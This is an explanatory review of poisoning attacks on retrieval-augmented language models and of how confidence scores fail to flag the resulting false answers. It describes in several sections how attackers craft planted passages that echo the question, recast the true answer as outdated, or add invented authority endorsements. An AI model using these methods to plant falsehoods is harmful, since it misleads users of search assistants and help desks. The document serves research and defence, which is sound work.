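# Poisoned retrieval passages that make grounded language models confidently wrong

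## Retrieval, planted passages and the confidence of an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Web search assistants, company help desks and tools that answer from a medical or legal library commonly work this way. The method lets a model use facts that were not in its training data, but it also gives anyone who can write to the collection a way to influence the answer. An attacker who plants a few false passages where the system will find them can often get the model to repeat the falsehood, frequently with high confidence. The confidence matters because many safeguards act only when they detect doubt.

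### How the system finds its passages

Before any question arrives, software cuts every document into passages. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a developers' guide to the company's search service, gives typical settings of 800 tokens per passage (a token is a word or a piece of one), with each passage sharing 400 tokens with the next. Because of this overlap, a sentence near a cut usually appears whole in one of the two passages. A separate, smaller model called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.

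When a question comes in, the encoder turns it into a vector too. The retriever scores each passage by how close its vector lies to the question's and hands the top k to the language model. OpenAI's service returns at most ten results by default, and experiments often use three or five. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the process in two lines:

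R(q, D) = the k documents Dᵢ in D with the highest σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the collection, E the encoder, σ the similarity score, F the language model, P its instructions and y the answer. Neither line depends on whether a passage is true. OpenAI's guide illustrates what σ measures with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% although it shares no keywords with the question, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares several and scores 28%. A sentence that put the landing in 1959 would differ from the true one by one digit and should score about as well.

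### Why builders call it grounding

Google Cloud defines grounding as connecting a model's output to verifiable sources, and promises fewer invented claims and links that let readers check the answer. Grounding should reduce invented claims because a model given the right passage can take the answer from it. Without retrieved passages, the model gives a closed-book answer, relying on what it learned in training, which covers rare facts poorly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should invent answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions.

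Retrieval brings large gains in practice. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested four commercial models on 783 factual questions, with web search off and then on. In the updated runs of August 2026, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5, from 73.1% to 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 41.4% to 74.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Few builders would give that up to avoid a possible attack. But even though the experiment involved no attacker, the models' confidence in their answers became inflated and matched their accuracy less well once search was available.

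A grounded answer can also still be false. A groundedness check tests whether the retrieved passages support an answer, so an answer copied faithfully from a false passage passes.

### What an attacker can plant

The answer to the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?" is Tami Lynn. A retriever might return a biographical passage that gives her name and birthplace. As one item in a benchmark of such edits, Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, changes "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" and leaves the surrounding text alone. The result is a poisoned passage, which still reads fluently and concerns the right subject but supports a wrong answer. The song question is the target question, and "Anne Archer" is the target answer. The attack success rate is the share of target questions on which the system gives the target answer.

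The attacker considered here can add text to the collection, for instance by publishing a web page that a crawler will pick up or by uploading a file to a shared drive. The attacker cannot change the model, its instructions or the user's question, and cannot delete genuine documents. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) catalogue 64 works on attacks in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Of these, 42 act mainly by inserting content before retrieval, including PoisonedRAG, which plants passages to alter the answers to known questions. The knowledge an attacker needs varies more between attacks. Tran and colleagues describe some methods that require access to the encoder's internals and others that need only observations of which documents the retriever tends to favour.

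A poisoned passage, as the term is used here, works as evidence and contains no instructions. Planted text can do damage in other ways, for example by carrying hidden instructions that the model follows (prompt injection).

Setiawan's test puts the edited passage among four others that lack the answer, so nothing in the context contradicts "Anne Archer". An attacker who can only add text, by contrast, leaves the genuine Tami Lynn passage in the collection, and the retriever may well fetch it too. One way to keep it out of the results is to plant several passages that outrank it.

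### Missing, irrelevant and false evidence

Retrieval also fails without attackers, and what the model does next depends heavily on the kind of failure. Evidence is *missing* when the passages are on topic but lack the answer, such as a history of soul music that never mentions who recorded the song. It is *irrelevant* when the passages are about something else. The Anne Archer passage is *coherent false evidence*, which is on topic and complete but wrong.

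Irrelevant evidence is fairly easy to handle, at least for systems that are allowed to decline to answer. *I Don't Know*, a 2026 study of systems designed to admit uncertainty, tested thirty questions with irrelevant passages on four RAG designs. The versions built on a GPT model replied that they did not know in 114 of 120 runs, and those built on a Mistral model did so in all 120. A small model in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) abstained on all 147 runs with off-topic context, even though it could clearly answer many of the questions without it. The model had been instructed to answer only from the retrieved text, which did not contain the answers.

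In that last result, the model declined because the passages did not contain an answer, regardless of what it might have recalled on its own. The Anne Archer passage, however, does contain an answer. Setiawan distinguishes noticing that evidence is missing, which depends on judging whether the passages are sufficient, from noticing that it is misleading, which requires checking the facts.

### Three ways to read confidence

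A confidence score is a number that a system treats as the chance that an answer is right. Developers get it in three main ways.

*Token probability* comes from inside the model. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, average the probabilities of the T tokens in the response:

P(mean) = (1/T) · Σₜ P(yₜ | y₍<t₎, X)

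where yₜ is the token at position t, y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it, and X is the retrieved context. If "Anne" gets 0.97 and "Archer" gets 0.99, the score is 0.98. The X is easy to overlook, but it changes what the number means. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) makes the point that such a score measures how well an answer fits the context supplied, so its value as a warning depends on what the retriever supplied.

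*Agreement between samples* needs only the model's outputs. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. If nine runs out of ten give "Anne Archer", the agreement score is 0.9. (Ren and colleagues also use ten runs, but they compare the outputs by similarity instead of counting matching answers.) Retrieval complicates this score too. When the retriever returns the same passages every time, agreement shows that the model reads them consistently, which *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) warns against mistaking for correctness.

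*Stated confidence* is a number, typically from 0 to 100, that the model is prompted to write beside its answer. It takes little extra computation and works with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the GPT-5 series and Google's Gemini-3-Flash well calibrated on hard science questions (GPQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), but neither test involves reading retrieved documents.

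### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated when it matches how often answers are in fact right: of all the answers scored at 0.8, four in five should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, a study of stated confidence in RAG, write it as

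ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

with N answers in all, |Bₘ| of them in bin m, and ten bins. The table works through an invented case of 100 answers that fall into only three of the bins.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
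| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| All | 100 | | | | 0.170 |

A perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Papers calculate ECE slightly differently (Setiawan uses the midpoint of each bin instead of its mean confidence), so small differences between published figures mean little. Liu and colleagues' figures are poor however ECE is calculated. They tested four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each answering from three Wikipedia passages found by ordinary retrieval, with no planted text. Averaged over four sets of questions, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 depending on the model and the retriever.

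ECE is an average, so a system can have a low ECE and still be confidently wrong on the one question an attacker targets. Suppose the attacker turns one right answer in a thousand into a wrong one and leaves its confidence at 0.95. The ECE over those thousand answers changes by at most 0.001.

The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the scores. For a confidence score, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a detector of poisoned passages, it is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.5. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible right-wrong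 pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. If a poisoned passage then raises the weaker wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.95, the right answer scores higher in only one pair and AUROC drops to 0.25. A user choosing between a right and a wrong answer would then do better to pick the less confident one.

### From a score to a decision

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models mostly did not act on their own stated confidence. That confidence rightly stayed steady as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but the models kept answering questions that, given their stated confidence, they should have declined. Builders therefore tend to put the decision to answer or abstain outside the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which tries to train the decision into the model, notes that confidence estimates typically need an external rule before they can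 be used to make a decision. The simplest such rule, given in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to abstain if and only if the stated confidence p is below a threshold t.

The choice of t depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.8 the penalty is 4 points, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. This score is zero at p = 0.8, rises to 0.5 at p = 0.9, and falls to −1 at p = 0.6.

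Instead of abstaining, a system can escalate a low-scoring case, which means passing it to more searching, a stronger model or a person. Kale, for instance, examines a set-up in which the model's confidence determines whether it searches the web. The table below applies a rule of this kind to the song question. The system answers at 0.8 or above, escalates from 0.5 up to 0.8, and abstains below 0.5. The confidence scores are invented, and the points are those earned before any escalation.

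| What the retriever returns | Model's best answer | Confidence | Decision | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine passage | Tami Lynn | 0.93 | Answer | +1 |
| Soul history without the singer's name | A guess | 0.55 | Escalate | 0 |
| Off-topic passages | A guess | 0.10 | Abstain | 0 |
| The edited passage | Anne Archer | 0.95 | Answer | −4 |

The rule works in the two middle rows. In the last row, it calculates an expected gain of 0.75 points from a confidence of 0.95 but loses 4 points. Neither the further search nor the person is used. A stricter threshold would not help, because with these scores any threshold high enough to block "Anne Archer" would also block "Tami Lynn".

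## How a few planted passages fix the answer

The model answers the song question with "Anne Archer" only if the retriever returns the edited passage and the model then takes its answer from that passage. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Its attack, also named PoisonedRAG, is the baseline that all the later attacks described below were designed to beat.

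### The two conditions

Let Γ be the set of passages the attacker plants, so that the retriever now searches D ∪ Γ, the old collection and the planted passages together. Let a be the target answer. With R for retrieval, F for the language model and P for its instructions, as before, a poisoned passage p should satisfy

p ∈ R(q, D ∪ Γ)  (retrieval)

F(q, {p}, P) = a  (generation)

In the second line the model reads p on its own. In a running system it reads p alongside whatever else ranked in the top k, and the attack success rate (ASR) over M target questions depends on that mixture:

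ASR = (1/M) · Σᵢ 1[F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ Γ), P) = aᵢ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the system gives the target answer and 0 if it does not. Zou and colleagues reason that a passage that works alone is more likely to work in company. That is plausible, but it is no guarantee, because a genuine passage in the same context can bring the model back to the right answer. Much of the later work on attacks is about closing that gap.

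The two conditions can also conflict. A bare copy of the question would top the ranking but give the model nothing to answer with, while a persuasive false paragraph might rank too low to be retrieved. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text. The first echoes the question, which raises the similarity score. The second is a false account of about thirty words, written by a language model to support the target answer. The attacker tests whether a model given only the second piece produces the target answer, and rewrites the piece if it doesn't. On average, this takes fewer than three attempts. In the black-box version, the attacker never sees the collection, the retriever or the victim model. A white-box version uses the retriever's internals to tune the first piece.

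On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, passages that combined the echo of the question with the false account produced the target answer for 97% of questions. The echo alone ranked in the top five every time but produced the target answer for only 3% of questions. The false account alone produced it for 69%, because the retriever returned only about half of the planted passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one article, the false account alone reached 100% because it ranked high enough without the echo.

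### PoisonedRAG against millions of passages

Zou and colleagues attacked three collections of passages: about 2.7 million from Wikipedia for Natural Questions, about 5.2 million from Wikipedia for HotpotQA, and 8.8 million from web documents for MS-MARCO. For each collection, they took 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question, the same number the system retrieved. Before the attack, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system answered 70% to 83% of these questions correctly.

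Across eight language models, the black-box attack succeeded on 88% to 97% of the Natural Questions targets, 93% to 99% of those from HotpotQA and 89% to 96% of those from MS-MARCO. Access to the retriever's internals made little difference, and in a few cases the success rate was lower with it. In a larger collection of 21 million passages, cut from a full copy of English Wikipedia, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets.

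With five planted passages competing for five places, the model usually saw no genuine passage, so a success rate near 100% mostly shows that models answer from the passages they get, as builders intend. The prompt even included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model could not find the answer in the passages, but this offered little protection because the passages did contain an answer.

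The scoring is also slightly generous, because it counts a success whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the response. One planted passage claimed that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe. GPT-4 replied that he wrote it in that universe but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours, and the automatic scoring counted this as a success. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions responses by hand, GPT-4's success rate fell from 97% to 92% and GPT-3.5's from 92% to 87%, while PaLM 2's rose by one percentage point. The success rate also doesn't measure confidence, so a hesitant "John Williams" counts the same as a confident one.

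More elaborate systems did somewhat better. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the retrieved passages before relying on them, still gave the target answer for 73% to 87% of questions. An agent that could search repeatedly before answering gave it for 72% of the questions in Natural Questions, 58% in HotpotQA and 52% in MS-MARCO.

An operator who tracked the system's overall accuracy would also miss the damage. The retriever returned a planted passage for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, and none of those answers changed.

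### Outnumbering the true passages

In a longer technical report of the same title, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some genuine passages also reach the model. They fixed how many of the five passages it read were poisoned. The table gives the black-box attack success rates.

| Poisoned passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
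| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

An attacker gains nothing by planting more passages than the system retrieves, because poisoned passages already fill the context. Retrieving more passages than the attacker planted weakens the attack, but only slowly. When the system retrieved 50 passages for each HotpotQA question, at most five of them poisoned, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

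Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the poisoned passages outnumber those that give the correct answer. In the first row of the table, a single poisoned passage among five won about half the time. This does not necessarily contradict their claim, because the other four passages do not all contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five passages for 50 of the Natural Questions, without any attack. Most questions had fewer than three passages that supported the correct answer, and only a few had four.

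For the song question, the five retrieved passages might be one that names Tami Lynn, one that names Anne Archer, and three about soul music in general. Each answer then has one passage supporting it, so a success rate near one half is about what one would expect. PoisonedRAG can therefore succeed without a majority of the passages, but an attacker who wants it to succeed reliably does need a majority. That requires planting more passages, which leaves more text for someone to notice.

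### Presenting the lie as a correction

CorruptRAG, the attack that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses one passage per question. The passage mentions the correct answer, describes it as outdated, and presents the target answer as the current one. The genuine Tami Lynn passage then looks like an old source rather than a contradiction. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to models' tendency to favour recent information. The attacker has to know the correct answer in advance, but can usually get it by asking the system.

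The attack uses either a fixed template or a version of it that a language model has rewritten as ordinary prose. When GPT-4o-mini answered Natural Questions with one planted passage per question, the template succeeded 97% of the time and the rewritten version 95%. PoisonedRAG, limited to one passage, succeeded 69% of the time. The retriever returned PoisonedRAG's passage for 99% of the questions, so the difference comes from what the model does after reading the passage.

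Two further results suggest that CorruptRAG does not need poisoned passages to outnumber correct ones. Its success rate stayed about the same when the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30. Under a defence that adds correct knowledge to the context, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's two versions still reached 80% and 81%.

CorruptRAG's passages do not look like commands. A detector that used a language model to look for injected instructions caught 95% of those in a conventional prompt-injection attack, but it flagged only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages. That is lower than the 20% of clean material it wrongly flagged.

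### Adding authority and a chain of evidence

AuthChain, the attack described in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), also plants a single passage, but this one covers every person, place and relation mentioned in the question. It therefore reads as a complete chain of evidence, while each genuine passage may hold only a fragment. AuthChain also adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. The endorsement is meant to override the model's closed-book answer.

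Averaged over six models, AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS-MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG with one passage averaged about 60%, 45% and 56% on the same questions. A passage with only the evidence chain or only the endorsement did worse than one with both, by more than 18 percentage points on average.

The most informative experiment in *One Shot Dominance* isolates the effect of endorsement. It uses 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly from memory. For each question, the researchers took a genuine document and replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, much as in the Anne Archer edit. They then made a second version with added signs of authority, and mixed each version with a growing share of correct documents. The table shows the share of questions on which the model gave the wrong answer.

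| Share of correct documents | GPT-3.5, plain edit | GPT-3.5, with authority | GPT-4o, plain edit | GPT-4o, with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.6% | 71.7% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 14.5% | 52.1% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 7.6% | 47.0% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

In the bottom row, the model sees three correct documents for each false one, and its memory probably agrees with the correct ones. It almost always resists the plain edit, but it fails nearly half the time when the edit adds an invented endorsement. GPT-4o resisted the plain edit better than the older GPT-3.5 did, but with the endorsement added, the two models were within a percentage point of each other.

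### ToxicRAG and the comparison of single-passage attacks

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combines the two ideas. Its planted passage describes how people used to accept the old answer until fabricated events overturned it, and how several authorities now agree on the new one. In the paper's example, newly catalogued studio contracts supposedly show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*.

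They also ran the earlier attacks under the same limit of one passage per question. The next table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, alongside the GPT-4o results from the CorruptRAG and AuthChain papers.

| Tested by | Model | Attack, one passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | PoisonedRAG | 52% | 67% | 61% |
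| | | CorruptRAG (rewritten) | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| *One Shot Dominance* | GPT-4o | PoisonedRAG | 44% | 54% | 25% |
| | | AuthChain | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | PoisonedRAG | 32% | 27% | 37% |
| | | CorruptRAG (rewritten) | 73% | 63% | 58% |
| | | AuthChain | 83% | 69% | 53% |
| | | ToxicRAG | 88% | 80% | 62% |

Only figures from the same test are worth comparing. PoisonedRAG scored 61% on MS-MARCO in one test and 25% in another, although both used GPT-4o and retrieved five passages. All three tests also come from people introducing their own attacks, and the new attack scored highest in each.

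ToxicRAG's lead is the least certain of these results. Lu and colleagues searched only 115 to 127 clean passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, rather than the full collections, so their retrieval results are weak evidence of how the attacks would perform in a collection of millions. Each figure comes from a single run, and different attacks may have been tested on different questions. A separate run of ToxicRAG with the same model, retriever and number of retrieved passages gave 71% on Natural Questions instead of 88%, and that difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain.

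In all three tests, PoisonedRAG limited to one planted passage does much worse than attacks that also explain why the other passages are wrong or why the planted one should be believed. A high rank matters less than such an explanation. In the ToxicRAG experiments on Natural Questions, a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded far more often.

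### Whether the attacks survive a real system

The tests so far put each poisoned passage into the collection whole. Real systems first cut documents into chunks, and *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this weakens the earlier attacks considerably. A cut can separate the false answer from the words that match the question, leaving the answer in a chunk that ranks too low to be retrieved.

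The test system used chunks of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred English words, and gave the model the top three. AuthChain's passages averaged about 115 words in these tests, so a single chunk would often be too small to hold one. Against Llama-3-8B, AuthChain succeeded on 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books, the best result of the four earlier attacks tested.

How much protection chunking gives depends on the settings. With the 800-token chunks and 400-token overlap that OpenAI's guide gives as typical, any planted text of up to 400 tokens would appear whole in at least one chunk. That limit covers every attack described here. Systems do not split very short documents. Hu and colleagues found that some of the earlier attacks worked better as chunks grew, though they argue that builders often prefer small chunks. Chunking therefore hinders attackers in some systems but is not a reliable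 defence.

An attacker also has to guess how users will word a question, and sources disagree on how much rephrasing weakens an attack. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate with five passages fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. *One Shot Dominance* reports almost no change for AuthChain. Hu and colleagues, however, found that rephrasing cut the success of the earlier attacks by a further 40% to 50%. This is likely because chunking had already weakened the attacks in their tests and there were only three places in the context to compete for, so a small drop in similarity was enough to push the poison out.

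Earlier conversation can also make an attack less effective. When *One Shot Dominance* put three rounds of related dialogue before the target question, AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that the dialogue may have contained support for the correct answer.

Hu and colleagues then built Confundo, an attack that recovers most of the success lost to chunking and rephrasing. They trained a small language model to write poisoned passages and rewarded it when the passages still worked after a cut at a random point and with several wordings of the question. The passages average about 31 words and are rather repetitive. On the Harry Potter questions, with Llama-3-8B answering, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain, and rephrasing reduced its success rate by only 7%.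 The rate stayed between 86% and 92% across different answering models.

The choice of questions probably makes all the attacks in this test look more effective than they are. One question asks which house now has the Quaffle, the ball in the books' invented sport. The answer depends on a particular scene, so a model has little memorized knowledge that could contradict a planted passage. AuthChain's experiment with well-known answers, where GPT-4o gave the false answer about half the time, may better show how the attacks perform on facts the model has learned.

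### How old the attacked models are

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, AuthChain, ToxicRAG and Confundo were all tested on models that are now more than a year old. The eight models in the PoisonedRAG experiments date from 2023 or earlier: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna. CorruptRAG's tests go up to GPT-4o, from 2024, and AuthChain's go up to a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. ToxicRAG is a recent attack, but it was tested on four older, smaller open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest model tested was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, which Hu and colleagues attacked with Confundo.

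The papers give only weak evidence on whether newer models resist these attacks better. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG with one passage succeeded about equally often against GPT-3.5 (54% of Natural Questions) and GPT-4o (52%). GPT-4o did resist a plain edit better, but that advantage mostly disappeared once the edit carried an endorsement. Confundo worked about as well on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on much smaller models. These results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do, so the percentages above should not be read as estimates for them.

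### Planted pages on the open web

An attacker also needs a place to publish the poisoned passages. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. For a search assistant that retrieves pages from the whole web, a personal website may be enough.

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tried this in early 2026. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that he created a page on his own site titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain writes that ChatGPT and Google were soon answering users' questions with the claim that he could eat more hot dogs than any other tech journalist, and that the whole thing took 20 minutes. Scientific American's interview about the test, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*,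 identifies the Google product as AI Overviews, the generated summary at the top of its search results.

Both conditions were easy to meet here. Gizmodo points out that the topic had almost no search interest, which made it easy to dominate. With few or no competing pages, the retriever had little else to return and the model had nothing to compare the claim with. The test confirms that a single page by one person can reach commercial systems used by hundreds of millions of people, but not that the page could have displaced a well-documented fact. CorruptRAG and AuthChain address that harder task in the laboratory.

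False pages can have this effect without anyone aiming them at a particular question. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes encountering what he calls an AI-fuelled feedback loop while finishing a story for the investigative newsroom ProPublica. The loop involved Google's answers and the fictional website of a real company, and he thought at first that he had missed something major in his reporting. One oddity was that the phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company were the same as those of a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and an obstetrics practice.

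## What poisoned context does to measured confidence

A few studies have measured how confident models are when they answer from poisoned passages, each using a different kind of confidence score. In all of them, poisoned context did not lower confidence nearly enough to match the errors it caused. It is less certain whether poisoned context raises confidence. Only two studies report a clear rise, and they don't show how much of it comes from the passages being false.

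### Token probability and agreement between samples

Ren and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, on 2Wiki, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In the clean condition, the model read five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. In the poisoned condition, PoisonedRAG passages replaced two of the five. The model answered each question ten times in each condition.

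Mean token probability was higher and varied less with the poisoned passages than with the clean ones, although conflicting passages are usually expected to make a model less certain. The ten answers to a question were also more alike. Ren and colleagues call this "blind confidence". A threshold on either score would let poisoned answers through more readily than clean ones, so they built their detector on the model's attention instead.

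This result appears to compare all answers given with poisoned passages to all those given with clean ones, so it is only indirectly about wrong answers. The poisoned group would include questions on which the attack failed, and the clean group would include ordinary mistakes. A small model reading five Wikipedia passages about a two-step question will often lack part of the evidence, and its hesitant answers in those cases lower the average confidence for clean passages.

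Averaging token probabilities also mixes the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in the wording. Suppose a ten-token answer has nine tokens of routine wording, each with a probability of 0.99, and one token that determines the name, with a probability of 0.50. The mean is 0.94. If the routine tokens each had a probability of 0.80, the mean would fall to 0.77, even though the model would be just as unsure of the name. A poisoned passage that supplies a ready-made sentence could therefore raise the score just by making the wording easier to predict.

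Token probabilities do pick up some retrieval errors. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) measured entropy across 2,000 ordinary RAG answers. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and it rose with the hallucination rate (r = 0.85). The paper also inspected 100 high-entropy failures and found that in 67 of them the top passage was on topic but factually contradictory. Because the inspection covered only high-entropy failures, it can't show how often a model repeats a false passage confidently, with low entropy.

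### The wording of answers

Users of a search assistant rarely see a probability, so they judge confidence from the wording. Yigit-Sert (2026) graded how confident the wording was in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*. The study tested two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Without any passages, GPT-4o answered 74 of the questions correctly and Llama answered 49.

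Each model then answered with three passages in its context. The true passages came from Wikipedia. Llama generated the false ones from a prompt that asked for a confident, encyclopedic tone and no disclaimers. The answering prompt told the model to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

Let W be the questions a model answers correctly from memory, and E(c) the ones among them that it gets wrong with context c. The two measures are

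Override rate(c) = |E(c)| / |W|

Confidence inflation(c) = mean grade over E(c) − mean grade over E(clean)

The grade is 0 for a hedged answer, 1 for a neutral one and 2 for an assertive one. Positive inflation means wrong answers given with context c sound more confident than those given with clean passages.

| Passages read | Override, GPT-4o | Override, Llama-3.1 | Inflation, GPT-4o | Inflation, Llama-3.1 |
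|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 true | 37.8% | 41.7% | 0 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) |
| 2 true, 1 false | 41.9% | 47.9% | 1.165 | 0.873 |
| 1 true, 2 false | 45.9% | 58.3% | – | – |
| 3 false | 56.8% | 56.3% | 1.607 | 1.591 |

An inflation of 1.6 is very large on a scale from 0 to 2. One model, given three false passages, replied that a pen is more useful than a sword in a physical fight and listed the pen's advantages.

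The top row is puzzling because both models lost about 40% of the answers they had known, even though the passages were supposedly true. Yigit-Sert found those passages by searching Wikipedia for each question together with its right answer, and suggests that some were noisy or incomplete. Wikipedia probably has no paragraph that settles the question about the pen and the sword, for example. The clean condition therefore probably includes many questions whose passages lack the needed evidence, and models often hedge when evidence is missing.

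The figures also imply that most wrong answers given with clean passages were graded 0. Grades stop at 2, so GPT-4o can only reach an inflation of 1.607 if its wrong answers with clean passages averaged 0.393 or less. There were 28 of those answers, so their grades add up to 11 at most, and at least 17 must have been 0. The same arithmetic gives at least 12 of about 20 for Llama. The study counts an answer as wrong if it doesn't state the right fact, so some of these answers may have been sensible admissions that the passages didn't help.

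Confidence inflation therefore compares assertive false answers with a small group of mostly hedged ones. The hedging disappears when the model receives false passages, which is still a real danger for a system that relies on hedging as a warning sign. But because the measure leaves out right answers, it does not show that a model sounds surer of a false answer than of a true one. In one of the study's examples, a model puts the number of neurons in the human brain at more than 86 billion when given true passages and approximately 97 billion when given false ones, and it states both equally firmly.

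The counts are also small. The rise in GPT-4o's override rate reflects an increase from 28 wrong answers to 42. A single answer moves Llama's rate by two percentage points, which is the whole difference between its last two rows. The grades are one person's judgement, and both models date from 2024.

### Falsehood or plain statement

Both studies share a confound. Poisoned passages state their answer outright, and ordinary passages often do not.

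Suppose a model is asked where the singer of "I'm gonna run away from you" was born. One clean passage might name Tami Lynn as the singer and another might give her birthplace, so the model has to combine them. A PoisonedRAG passage repeats the question and then gives a birthplace. The model could easily be more confident in the poisoned passage because it is easier to use, whether or not it is true.

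Write C for average confidence. The gap that Ren and colleagues measured is then the sum of two effects:

C(false, stated) − C(true, scattered) = [C(false, stated) − C(true, stated)] + [C(true, stated) − C(true, scattered)]

The confidence gap between poisoned and clean passages can reflect both the falsehood of the poisoned passages and the fact that they state an answer outright. True passages that state the answer outright help separate these effects. Suppose confidence is 0.95 with poisoned passages and 0.75 with clean ones. If the true passages that state the answer also produce 0.95, falsehood adds nothing. If they produce 0.80, falsehood accounts for 0.15 of the gap and stating the answer outright accounts for 0.05.

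The middle term would be easy to measure. A researcher could replace the target answer in each poisoned passage with the right one, keep every other word the same, and put the passage in the same place in the context. The questions would need to be chosen carefully, because a false passage may contradict the model's memory and the other passages, whereas a true one agrees with them, and that alone could change confidence. Using questions that the model can't answer from memory would remove part of this difference.

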